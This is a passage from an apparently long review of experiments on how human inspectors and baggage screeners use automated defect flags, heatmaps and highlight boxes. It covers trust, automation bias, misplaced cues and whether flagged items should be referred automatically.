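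Master, Jiang and colleagues (2005), in *Measurement of trust over time in hybrid inspection systems*, measured trust across three blocks of trials. Trust changed significantly when the system was biased towards misses or false alarms, but not when it was neutral. The researchers also examined which component of trust best predicted the overall rating. Faith in the system was a predictor in every block for both biased systems. For the system biased towards misses, predictability became a predictor only from the second block on. If a plant surveys its inspectors' trust in the first week, the results may therefore no longer hold once the inspectors have seen how the machine errs.

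### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Many flagging systems also mark where the supposed defect is. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that tested such marks on photographs of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, and each faulty mould had a single small defect. A message showed whether the machine had classified the mould as faulty, and participants then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message read "faulty".

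The researchers wrote the machine's verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, instead of using a real model, so that they could control every kind of error. Two thirds of the moulds were faulty. In 70% of trials the machine was right in every respect. The other 30% were split equally between missed faults, false calls and miscues, in which the box was on a sound bar of a faulty mould.

Thirty people from a university participant pool took part in each experiment. The first lasted about an hour and used six types of fault, from air bubbles, which people missed 4% of the time, to fractures, which they missed 45%. The second used only fractures, on a uniform background, and each person judged 300 moulds. The researchers replaced four participants, including one who fell asleep and one who had been judging the machine instead of the chocolate. The table gives the results of the second experiment.

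| Mould and machine verdict | Wrong decisions without box | Wrong decisions with box | Seconds without box | Seconds with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, flagged, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Faulty, flagged, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Faulty, not flagged | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Good, flagged | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Good, not flagged | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 | 3.5 |

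A correct box nearly eliminated misses, and a misplaced one almost doubled them. The other differences in error rates were too small to distinguish from chance. The first experiment had the same pattern with smaller effects. There, a correct box cut misses from 19% to 5%, and a misplaced one raised them from 17% to 27%.

Eye tracking showed how the misplaced boxes caused misses. In the second experiment, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when a box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault on 54% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 75% of trials with no box. Few people skipped the search entirely, and search time varied gradually from person to person. They typically checked the box, saw a sound bar and concluded that the machine had raised a false alarm. The message was always correct, so they would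 have been right every time if they had followed it and ignored the box.

The boxes still helped overall in the second experiment, cutting misses from about 32% to 11% across the faulty moulds that the machine flagged. Of every 85 such moulds, 15 had a misplaced box, and those 15 accounted for around six in seven of the remaining misses. If correct and misplaced boxes kept the same effects, boxes would do more harm than good only when more than about 55% of them were misplaced. In practice, people would probably stop trusting the boxes long before that.

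Factories have a practical reason to score marks separately from flags, as Deng does. If the machine correctly flags a board but marks the wrong place, a reviewer who clears the board looks careless in the records, even though she may have checked the place that was marked.

Boxes also let people dismiss false calls a second faster without making significantly more mistakes. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the material, since any irregularity in the chocolate was a fault and people only had to see whether something was there. On a circuit board, the reviewer must often decide whether a dull joint is a defect or just ugly, and a box might sway that judgement. Other researchers have tested heatmaps on factory workers, who face this kind of decision.

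### Good aids underused, poor aids followed

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job in sessions of about an hour. The students judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were. After a practice phase, the students made 60 decisions alone. They then trained with an aid that displayed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass", and made 200 more decisions with its help. The cues were right 90% of the time for one group of 40 students and 70% of the time for the other. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

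Wiczorek and Meyer measured how well people separated good products from faulty ones, independently of any bias towards one answer. The students' average ability when working alone corresponds to about 81% correct decisions for someone with no such bias. The table converts the other results in the same way. The column for best use assumes that the aid's errors were independent of the student's and applies the rejection rule to both.

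| Aid | Aid alone | Best use of the aid | Students with feedback | Students without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 92% | 89% | 84% |
| Poor | 70% | 84% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the good aid did not do significantly better than they had alone, and they would have been right more often if they had simply copied the aid. With feedback, they nearly matched it. Students with the poor aid did worse than they had alone, and feedback did not help them.

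Under the rejection rule, the ideal threshold shift with a 90% aid is about 1.2 units in the direction of the cue, on the scale that Wiczorek and Meyer use for compliance and reliance. Students without feedback moved their thresholds 0.8 units after a red cue and 0.6 after a green one. Students with feedback moved them 1.1 and 1.2 units, respectively.

For the poor aid, the rule recommends a shift of about 0.5, and the students' average shifts were between 0.2 and 0.6. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute the students' losses to overuse of a bad system. But if the aid's errors were independent of the students' errors, shifts of this size should have improved their decisions slightly. The students may instead have examined the bars less carefully once a cue appeared, or grown tired during a block of 200 decisions.

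Wiczorek and Meyer expected people to weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in themselves and follow whichever was greater. The ratings gave little support for this. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied on it more, with a correlation of 0.31, but their self-confidence did not predict how they used it. The researchers now suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel obliged to take some of its advice and to contribute something themselves.

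Feedback after every decision is hard to provide in a factory, because often nobody knows the right answer. On the line that Rao and colleagues describe, the second operator with the microscope could tell the first which rejected pins were sound. But nobody examines the pins the first operator cleared, so she would hear about her false rejects and not her escapes, which could teach her to reject fewer pins.

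A cheaper measure is to tell people how often the machine errs. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 novices look for mines in simulated sonar images, using software that drew a box around suspected mines. The software gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine in one block and 24% in another. It missed fewer mines when it gave more false alarms, so its overall accuracy stayed at 83%. People who were told the false-alarm rate trusted the software more, and their readiness to report a mine hardly changed between the blocks. Uninformed people reported mines more readily when the software gave more false alarms.

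Neither the information nor the software improved detection. After some practice, participants were right 84% of the time without the software and 81% to 82% of the time with it. These novices were already about as good as the software and had no way of knowing which of its boxes to doubt.

### Better machines, extra work and effort

Athey and colleagues predicted that people would make less effort when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. According to Collins, they had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to receive different algorithmic recommendations or none. A summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that recruiters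 with the weaker AI were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended.

Recruiters review résumés for a living, so they are a better guide to how inspectors behave than students are. But a résumé offers many clues, and a recruiter who looks longer can find more of them. In the gauge experiment, people monitored good and poor software equally badly, which suggests that the effect of software quality on effort depends on the task.

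The effort of acting on a decision can also matter. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

People who had to type the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong figures through but objected to fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other worker characteristics. A reviewer at an inspection station faces a similar imbalance if "good" takes one click while "bad" needs a defect code and a rework ticket. Her accuracy might not change either, but if an escape costs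 as much as 50 scrapped boards, the factory loses money when each false reject she avoids is replaced by an escape.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and offered some workers a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus had a meaningful effect on how workers handled the seven figures that followed. Workers with a favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptical workers did. This finding is weaker than the others because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the workers had completed the attitude survey.

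The type of error affected detection much more than any of the experimental changes did. Workers caught 82% of figures with a misspelled digit, but only 31% of those that broke a rule for what counted as a valid figure. Bonuses and warnings will not help reviewers recognise defects they do not understand.

### Why the results disagree

Some of these experiments find too much trust in the machine and others too little, partly because of the standard of comparison. The students in Tel Aviv partly followed both aids. This was too little trust when the aid was better than they were. When it was worse, their results fell, and the researchers counted this as too much trust. An inspector with the same habits could therefore seem sceptical on one production line and too trusting on another.

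The effort that checking takes also matters. People caught the software's misses when they had only the gauges to watch and overlooked them when they also had to fly the simulator. In the chocolate experiments, most people checked the box, which took only a glance. They cut short their check of the other 80 bars, which was hard to do within five seconds.

Some errors involve both too little trust and too much. A participant who cleared a faulty mould because the box was empty trusted the flag too little and the box too much. Less effort is not always a fault. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers lost little accuracy by hurrying when the AI was confident. Whether a person relies too much on the machine depends on what more checking would have found, so a study cannot identify over-reliance by measuring only time or agreement with the machine.

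The flags in these experiments were also much better than those on many production lines.

| Experiment | Participants | Items judged with the machine, after practice | Share of items defective | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, second experiment | 30 | 300 | 67% | 85% |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, good aid | 40 | 200 | 50% | 90% |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, poor aid | 40 | 200 | 50% | 70% |
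| Knocton and colleagues | 70 | 200 | 50% | 79% or 87% |

Most flags in these experiments are correct, so ignoring one is usually a mistake, whereas on the example line, with its defect rate of 1% and PPV of 16%, ignoring one is usually right. The high share of correct flags may be why the novices looking for mines did not start to ignore the software when its false alarms doubled, since about four in five of its boxes still contained a mine. A fair test of the cry-wolf effect needs far more false alarms, and some of the better data on it come from professional baggage screeners.

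Students may also differ from trained inspectors in how they use a machine's advice. Müller and colleagues cite research on mammograms in which computer prompts helped the less able readers but made the more able ones worse. If this applies to factories, experiments with novices will overstate how much highlights help experienced inspectors, and could even show a benefit where highlights do harm.

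Participants in these experiments used a machine for at most two hours or so, in the flight simulator, and the workers checking emissions figures used one for about nine minutes. Each participant in the second chocolate experiment saw 30 false calls, while the reviewer on the example line gets 495 from a single run of 10,000 boards and then starts on the next run. To detect a loss of skill, a researcher would have to test the same inspectors without the machine before they began using it and again after months of work.

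## Trials with factory and materials-testing inspectors

Few people in the laboratory experiments had inspected anything for a living. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with people who had. In June and July 2021, the researchers gave workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, a copy of a real Siemens inspection task, with a machine's advice on every board.

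### A score with and without a heatmap

Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject photographs of 200 circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards (14%) were defective, with missing, wrong or faulty components. The screen also showed a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, which the software calculated by comparing the photograph with images of good boards. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could be wrong, but not how often.

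The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap. The final sample had 22 workers in the score-only group and 26 in the heatmap group, with an average of 13.8 years' experience. All of them saw every board, so this was assisted review.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved. The last two columns of the table show the average results as numbers of boards.

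| | Balanced accuracy | Defects caught | Defective boards approved, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the bare score | 88.6% | 82.0% | 5 | 8 |
| Workers with the heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

The heatmap did not slow the workers down, and both groups typically took about five seconds per board. Nineteen of the 26 workers with a heatmap did better than the software alone. They did better almost entirely because they rejected fewer good boards. On average, they let through as many defective boards as the software did.

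### Overruling a machine that is right

Workers who saw only the score would have made fewer mistakes if they had always followed the software. They overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions, which corrected about four of its five errors. But they also overruled 6.5% of its 195 correct predictions, which added about 13 new errors. Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions and only 1.4% of the correct ones, so they fixed nearly all five errors and added about three.

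A factory that tests its reviewers only on the machine's mistakes would therefore miss most of the harm they do, which comes from overruling correct decisions. The machine makes far more correct decisions than mistakes, so even a reviewer who catches 86% of the mistakes has many more chances to overrule the machine wrongly than to correct it.

Senoner and colleagues argue that a heatmap lets workers check the software's prediction against what they know about the product. A low score alone doesn't show a worker where to look, and if she searches the whole board and finds nothing, she may conclude that the software is wrong. With a heatmap, she can compare one spot with the picture of the good board. The heatmap need not change her trust in the software to help her in this way. When asked afterwards whether they could trust the software, the two groups gave average ratings of 4.9 and 5.0 out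 of 7.

Most of the defects that workers approved were on boards the software had correctly flagged. The published averages imply that workers who saw only the score approved 17% to 19% of those boards, while workers who had the heatmap approved about 7%. These mistaken approvals matter most when workers review only flagged boards.

If the same workers and software were used on the example line, with its 1% defect rate, and the workers reviewed only flagged boards, they would see about 93 defective boards and 173 good ones for every 10,000 produced. If their error rates stayed the same, workers with a heatmap would save nearly all the good boards but release about seven defective ones. Before labour costs, their review would save money only if releasing a defective board cost less than scrapping about 25 boards. For workers who saw only the score, the limit would be between 7 and 11 boards.

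The percentages for wrong predictions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the software was wrong on only five boards. In decisions on those boards, workers with only a score left 15 of 110 errors uncorrected, and workers with a heatmap left 4 of 130. The pattern did not appear in a parallel trial with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those with a heatmap overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those with only a score.

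The type of image may explain the difference. Good boards of one type look alike, so a worker can check a highlighted spot against a reference picture, but healthy chest X-rays vary too much for such a check. Inspecting castings with irregular surfaces may be more like reading X-rays. The Siemens trial also did not compare correct heatmaps with misplaced ones, the comparison that showed in the chocolate-mould experiments that a wrong highlight can do harm.

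### Who was left out

The researchers excluded eight of the 56 workers under rules they had registered in advance. Six had run out of time, one had approved every board and one had done far worse than the rest. Five of the six who ran out of time had been shown only the score, although chance could explain that imbalance.

Including all 56 workers barely changes the results. The heatmap's advantage is 8.1 percentage points in balanced accuracy and 11.6 in defects caught. But if only the very weak performer is added back, the advantage in defects caught falls to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The advantage in balanced accuracy remains significant under every combination of exclusions.

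All the workers inspected the boards with the software, because the researchers wanted as many people as possible in the two groups they were comparing. The trial therefore cannot show whether the score alone helped or hindered the workers. It did help online volunteers who did the same task, some of whom worked without the software. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% for volunteers without the software, 81.4% for those with the score alone and 87.6% for those with the heatmap.

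On this task, the experienced factory workers gained as much from the heatmap as the novice volunteers did. It improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers and 6.3 points for the volunteers. This result does not support the concern that experiments with novices exaggerate the benefit of highlights.

### Why one session says little about fatigue

At five seconds a board, each worker's 200 boards take about 17 minutes. The software raised 29 flags, of which 26 were correct, for a PPV of 90%. With only three false calls, workers had little reason to start ignoring flags, as in the laboratory experiments. On a line with a defect rate of 1%, the same software would have a PPV of about 35%, and a reviewer would see more false calls in one shift than in dozens of these sessions.

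Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common than in the workers' normal jobs, but point out that both groups saw the same images. The comparison between the groups is therefore fair, though either group might catch a smaller share of defects when only one board in a hundred is bad.

The heatmap was also new to the workers, and the session was unusual. One session cannot show whether, after months of correct heatmaps, workers would stop looking at the rest of the board or learn to recognise the kinds of highlight that usually turn out to be dirt.

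### Where errors enter in materials testing

Materials testers use non-destructive testing to look for flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. In mechanised testing, equipment helps to collect the data and an inspector evaluates them on a screen. In her doctoral thesis, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, defended in 2015, Bertović (2016) studied the risks of using mechanised testing to inspect canisters for spent nuclear fuel.

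Bertović began with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists how each step of a task could fail, why, and with what consequences. The analysis found possible failures when inspectors collect data and when they evaluate them, with causes in the inspector, the technology or the organisation. The existing safeguards were not sufficient, so she considered new ones, including a second inspector and software that finds and measures flaws. She warned that each could create new risks.

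An analysis like this depends on the judgement of the people who carry it out. Here, the analysts gave a lower risk rating to eddy-current testing, which detects flaws in metal by the disturbance they cause in electric currents, because they trusted the software that helps evaluate the data. The rating assumed that inspectors would use the software well, and Bertović then tested that assumption.

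### Checking an automated report

Seventy trainees in materials testing checked a report that they believed an automated aid had produced. They knew enough about testing to understand the task, but had never evaluated such data. The report covered seven images of a weld with 36 flaws. Bertović had prepared it herself, with seven errors: it omitted three flaws, gave the wrong size for two and listed two that did not exist. The trainees had to check the entries against the images, measure the flaws and correct the report.

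Bertović excluded two trainees who had apparently misunderstood the task, leaving results from 68. The table compares the report they received with the average report they handed in.

| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 92% | 95% |
| Correct sizes, among flaws found | 94% | 87% |
| False alarms | 2 | 1.5 |

The trainees added some missing flaws and removed some false alarms, but they made the measurements worse. On average they accepted 1.75 of the three omissions, about one of the two wrong sizes and about one of the two false alarms. Everyone accepted at least one error, and 48 of the 68 also changed at least one correct size to a wrong one. Bertović thinks they may have made these changes because they misunderstood the task.

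Many trainees trusted the report too much on some entries and too little on others. Forty-one accepted two or more of its errors and also made mistakes on entries that had been correct. The two kinds of mistake were almost uncorrelated across trainees. If a plant responded to missed flaws by telling its inspectors to be more sceptical, they might therefore spoil more measurements without catching more of the machine's errors.

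The instructions required trainees to measure every flaw, but screen recordings of 44 trainees showed that only 39% did. Those who accepted at least two of the aid's three omissions had zoomed in and measured less often than the others. This fits automation complacency, but the experiment had no group without an aid, so it cannot show whether the trainees would have found the omitted flaws on their own.

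Bertović also varied how she described the aid to the trainees. Half read that its results were "almost always correct", and half that they were "not always correct". The wording made no difference to how they rated the aid. The two descriptions are similar, and every trainee met an error by the tenth entry, so they could soon judge the aid for themselves.

The timing of that discovery may matter more. Trainees who spotted their first error among the first seven entries accepted an average of 2.9 of the aid's seven errors, while those who spotted it later accepted 4.1. Part of this difference could reflect attentiveness, since careful people notice errors sooner and also catch more of them. But Bertović had randomised the order of the images, and trainees who met an error earlier tended to notice one earlier, so the timing depended partly on chance. A plant could, at little expense, show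 new reviewers some of the machine's mistakes on their first day and see whether this helps.

Defects are difficult to measure even when inspectors have no software output to check. Aust and Donskoy (2025) describe a traditional method for measuring damage to aircraft engine parts, in which an inspector makes a replica, cuts it and judges its dimensions on a projector. They write that the method is prone to inconsistent measurements and human error. When acceptance depends on a defect's size, a reviewer who finds the defect can still make the wrong decision by mismeasuring it.

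### Checking a colleague's report

A factory that distrusts automated aids could use a second inspector instead. Bertović also tested this, with 55 people, most of them trainees. They checked a report on ultrasonic images that was supposedly written by a colleague and contained 13 errors. They found more flaws than the report had listed and removed most of its false alarms, but their corrected versions had, on average, as many sizing errors as the original.

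Some checkers read that the colleague had long experience in ultrasonic testing. Bertović expected them to check less carefully, but they did not. In another experiment, people who believed that a partner would repeat their inspection worked as well as they did alone.

These results are less reassuring than they seem, because about a third of the colleague's report was wrong, which gave the checkers plenty of evidence against his supposed expertise. An inspector who checks a colleague's reports for a year and finds almost no errors may behave differently. Bertović cites a 1986 survey by Wheeler and others in which 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find something a colleague had missed.

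She also criticises calling it a second pair of eyes when a supervisor watches the inspector or looks over the report sheets. For the second check to work, both people must actively inspect the part, and she recommends that the second not know what the first found. On a circuit-board line, this would mean giving some boards to another reviewer without showing them the first verdict.

Even trials with real inspectors may overstate how carefully they normally check, because being studied can also change how people work. Bertović kept her participants anonymous because, in an earlier study, experienced inspectors who feared their superiors' judgement had spent hours on an area they normally finished much faster. They returned to their usual way of working once the researchers assured them of anonymity.

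### Inspectors and machines on engine blades

In aircraft engine maintenance, inspectors look for nicks, dents, tears and bends in compressor blades. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022) compared three automated tools with 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly operators from a maintenance company. People and tools inspected the same items separately, so the study shows how well each performed, but not how inspectors respond to a tool's flags.

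| Items | People's accuracy | Tool's accuracy | Seconds per item, people | Seconds per item, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 photographs of removed blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (image-processing software) | 15 | 0.2 |
| 20 images from inside an assembled engine | 63.8% | 47.4% (trained model) | 21 | 0.025 |
| 26 blades in the hand | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) | 22 | 55 |

The image-processing software found only 42.2% of the defects and flagged 27.8% of the good blades. If inspectors reviewed only the flagged blades, they would never see the other 58% of the defects. The software missed defects partly because its developers had designed it to find damage on the edges of blades, while the sample also included dents on the surface.

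The trained model was a commercial prototype for borescopes, the thin cameras that inspectors insert into an engine. Its developers had trained it to mark anything unusual and leave the judgement to a person. Yet it missed every bend, and it flagged good blades about half as often as people did. A tool with these results would be a poor first stage of inspection. It might do better with video, which shows each blade from several angles, and newer models may have improved.

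The scanner was right on all 26 blades, but that is a small sample. A tool with a true error rate of 11% would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting 26 in a row right. The study also did not test how deposits on blade edges affect the scanner. Scanning took more than twice as long as a person needed, and preparing the scan can take up to four times as long again.

People were also inconsistent, giving the same verdict 82.5% of the time when they saw the same blade twice, while the tools always gave the same one. A plant could measure its own reviewers' consistency by occasionally giving them the same unit again without telling them. It would not need to know whether the unit was defective, but the check would not catch a reviewer who is consistently wrong.

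Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021), in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, list earlier studies of unaided inspection in other industries, with accuracies from 52% for highway bridges to 76% for acoustic tiles. If the reviewer in the worked example recognised only 75% of the real defects among her flagged boards, instead of 90%, she would release about 24 defective boards. Review would then save money only if each escape cost less than about 20 scrapped boards, down from 50.

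In their own experiment, 50 practitioners judged photographs of 12 blades before and after cleaning. Accuracy was 86.8% on the clean blades and 66.8% on the dirty ones. Trained inspectors searched more systematically than engineers and assembly operators, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Job title was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, at least for photographs of these 12 blades.

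Deposits on the blade edges also caused most of the image-processing software's false calls, and the trained model marked harmless deposits as defects. Both people and software had trouble with small nicks and dents. A reviewer who checks the software's flags on dirty blades may therefore make the same mistakes as the software, like the reviewer misled by glare in the decision model. Mechanics can clean removed blades before inspection, but a borescope inspection takes place inside the assembled engine, where the blades are usually still dirty.

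## Trials with airport baggage screeners

The engine-blade studies tested people and tools separately. At an airport checkpoint, a certified screener and a detection system analyze the same X-ray image, and Swiss researchers have tested how screeners respond to the system's flags in several trials.

Cabin baggage screeners see an image of every bag, so they do assisted review. The machine draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. It does not look for guns and knives, which screeners must find unaided. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) notes that European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. As far as the published accounts show, few factory reviewers in the earlier trials had to requalify like this.

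An airport can handle a flagged bag in two ways. With *on-screen clearing*, the screener decides whether the frame is a false call and sends only suspicious bags to a second check, where a colleague tests for traces of explosives or opens the bag. With *automatic referral*, every flagged bag goes to the second check. A factory with a second test for flagged units has the same choice.

### Half of the true flags ignored

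Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested on-screen clearing with 122 screeners on a checkpoint simulator (*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, 2020). Hügli described the trial further in Issue 25 of *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich research centre that also supplies training software to airports.

The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. Trained screeners recognise the battery, trigger, detonator and wires of a complete bomb. A bare explosive has none of these parts and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

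The researchers simulated three detection systems. The first resembled machines then in use, and the second flagged fewer bags of both kinds. The third represented an airport that uses the first system on only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk.

| System | Hit rate | False-call rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Accuracy | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 81% | 0.3 | 28% |
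| Fewer false calls | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 92% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 89% | 0.3 | 32% |

Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the bell curves for bags with and without explosives. The sensitivity and accuracy figures here are calculated from the hit and false-call rates. The accuracy calculation also assumes that about 8.5% of images contained explosives, as the PPVs imply.

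With the current system, screeners ignored about half of the true flags on bare explosives. Even with the machine's help, they found fewer of these explosives than the machine flagged by itself. The researchers call this a strong cry-wolf effect, but screeners might have cleared some of these flags under any system because the material in the frame looked harmless.

Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs, however, even with the system that flagged only 21%. They were confident of recognising a bomb and needed little help. Similarly, in the trial by Chavaillaz and colleagues, which used guns and knives, an aid improved the detection performance of students but not that of certified screeners. But that trial had only 15 people in each group and used grey images instead of the coloured ones screeners normally see.

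In the Siemens trial, by contrast, a heatmap helped experienced workers as much as novices. The results may differ because the trials made different comparisons. All the Siemens workers had the machine's score, while the screeners' control group had no aid.

### Why PPV predicted compliance

Accuracy would have been a poor measure of these systems. The risk-based system found only a quarter as many explosives as the current one, yet it was more accurate because most bags are harmless and it seldom flagged harmless bags. Sensitivity predicted how much the machine improved detection, and PPV predicted how often screeners acted on a flag.

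The rejection rule predicts lower compliance when PPV is lower, but it does not justify ignoring half of the true flags here. At a PPV of 0.3, there are only about 2.3 false flags for every true one, and missing a bomb is far worse than making two or three unnecessary searches.

Compliance was almost equal to PPV for all three systems, but this does not show that screeners judged flags well if compliance is counted over all flags, true and false, as in the group's later papers. A perfect screener, who upheld every true flag and cleared every false one, would have compliance equal to PPV. If PPV were 30%, so would someone who upheld 30% of flags at random. A factory that records only the share of flags its reviewers uphold therefore cannot tell whether they are upholding the right ones.

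These screeners acted on true flags more often than on false ones, and cleared most of the bags that the current system wrongly flagged. As a result, they sent about as many harmless bags to the second check with that system as with the other two, even though it wrongly flagged four times as many.

Hügli and colleagues advise giving screeners clear instructions when PPV is below 50%. In CASRA's newsletter, the instruction is to send every flagged bag to the second check. The advice would apply to almost every system at a real checkpoint, where only 1% to 2% of images contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated. At those rates, the current system would have a PPV of 4% to 8%. If 2% of images contained explosives, a machine with a hit rate of 80% could wrongly flag at most 1.6% of other bags and still reach a PPV of 50%. The example circuit-board line, with its PPV of 16%, is also well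 below 50%.

### A frame in the wrong place

A frame can also draw attention away from a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Chavaillaz and colleagues tested this with 112 screeners during their working hours in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025). They excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete results, leaving 99.

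Each screener judged 534 images and had up to 15 seconds per image. Bombs appeared in 12% of the images, guns in 6% and knives in 6%. The machine correctly flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and put another 32 frames on bags without a bomb. Only the placement of those 32 frames differed between the groups.

| Group | Bags with a wrong frame | Bombs found by screeners | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
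| False calls only | 32 harmless | 93% | 2.9 |
| Miscues only | 16 with a gun, 16 with a knife | 92% | 3.0 |
| Both errors | 16 harmless, 8 with a gun, 8 with a knife | 90% | 3.0 |

The small differences in bombs found and in trust could be due to chance. But screeners in both groups with miscues missed about eight percentage points more knives than those with false calls only. The increase was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise. The share of harmless bags that screeners rejected did not differ significantly between the groups and did not exceed the machine's false-call rate of 7%.

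The eight points are an average over all 32 knives, but at most half of them had a misplaced frame in the same image. If only those images caused the extra misses, the loss on them was about 16 points in the miscues-only group and 32 in the group with both errors. Misplaced frames may therefore cause more misses per image when mixed with ordinary false calls. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscues-only group learned that a wrong frame meant a weapon somewhere else. Screeners could not use this clue when some wrong frames were on harmless bags, as most are at a real checkpoint.

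In the baggage trials, frames marking possible explosives led screeners to miss knives, which the machine was not designed to detect. In the chocolate-mould experiments, the defect that inspectors missed because of a misplaced box was of a kind the machine was designed to detect. As with the knives, a circuit-board system that checks for bad solder could distract a reviewer from a missing component.

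Trust ratings would not have revealed the problem, because all three groups rated their trust in the machine at about three out of seven. The miscues-only group nevertheless acted on wrong frames less often than the others.

The researchers' advice has varied. The paper recommends sending every flagged bag to a second check, while CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) advises screeners to inspect the whole image after a flag. The second remedy is cheaper but less convincing, because participants missed more knives even though the experimenters had told them that a wrong frame might accompany a gun or knife elsewhere. An explicit instruction to search the whole image could still help, since the trial did not test one.

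All the screeners came from one airport, and many of the effects were small. The researchers expect misplaced frames to do more harm at work, where weapons are much rarer than in the trial. Newer computed tomography scanners, which produce three-dimensional images, may do less harm because they make fewer false calls.

### Clear the flag or refer the bag

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) provides the clearest case for automatic referral. The study tested 100 screeners and analysed results from 98. They looked for bombs inside laptops and other electrical devices, which hide the wires and detonators that screeners look for. One group saw the devices in separate trays, without a machine's help. A second group also saw them in trays, but with a machine that flagged 75% of bombs and wrongly flagged 9% of images without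 bombs. A third group had the same machine but saw the devices packed inside bags, which made the task harder.

The machine helped screeners find more bombs in trays, but they still ignored 42% of its correct flags and missed 60% of the bombs it didn't flag. The group with packed bags ignored 54% of the correct flags and missed 82% of the unflagged bombs. In both groups, screeners using the machine found fewer bombs than it flagged on its own.

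The next table shows estimated results if every flagged item went to a second check that found every bomb. The estimates assume that screeners would treat unflagged items as they did in the trial.

| Devices and procedure | Bombs found, of 100 | Needless checks, per 10,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| In trays, screener clears flags | 54 | 936 |
| In trays, automatic referral | 85 | 1,719 |
| In bags, screener clears flags | 39 | 345 |
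| In bags, automatic referral | 80 | 1,173 |

Automatic referral finds 31 to 41 more of every 100 bombs, but requires about 800 extra checks per 10,000 harmless items. Screeners would still have to look at unflagged bags, because the machine missed a quarter of the bombs.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to screeners relying too much on the machine. This is plausible, but each screener saw only four such bombs, and no group judged packed bags without the machine. Some of these bombs may have been too hard to see. The evidence that screeners ignored correct flags is firmer, because the machine had marked the right place and the screener still cleared the bag.

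Automatic referral is practical only if the second check can keep up with the referrals. CASRA's newsletter cites simulations in which a checkpoint could check all flagged bags without slowing down if the machine wrongly flagged about 5% of bags, but it describes 20% as unworkable. On the example circuit-board line, referral would send 590 of every 10,000 boards, or about 6%, to a second test. That test has to provide information that the photograph lacks, such as an electrical measurement of the circuit.

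On Rao and colleagues' circuit-board line, sending every flagged pin to the microscope would catch the defects that the first operator now wrongly clears. She would then have little to do, so the plant might move her to the microscope.

### Threat image projection

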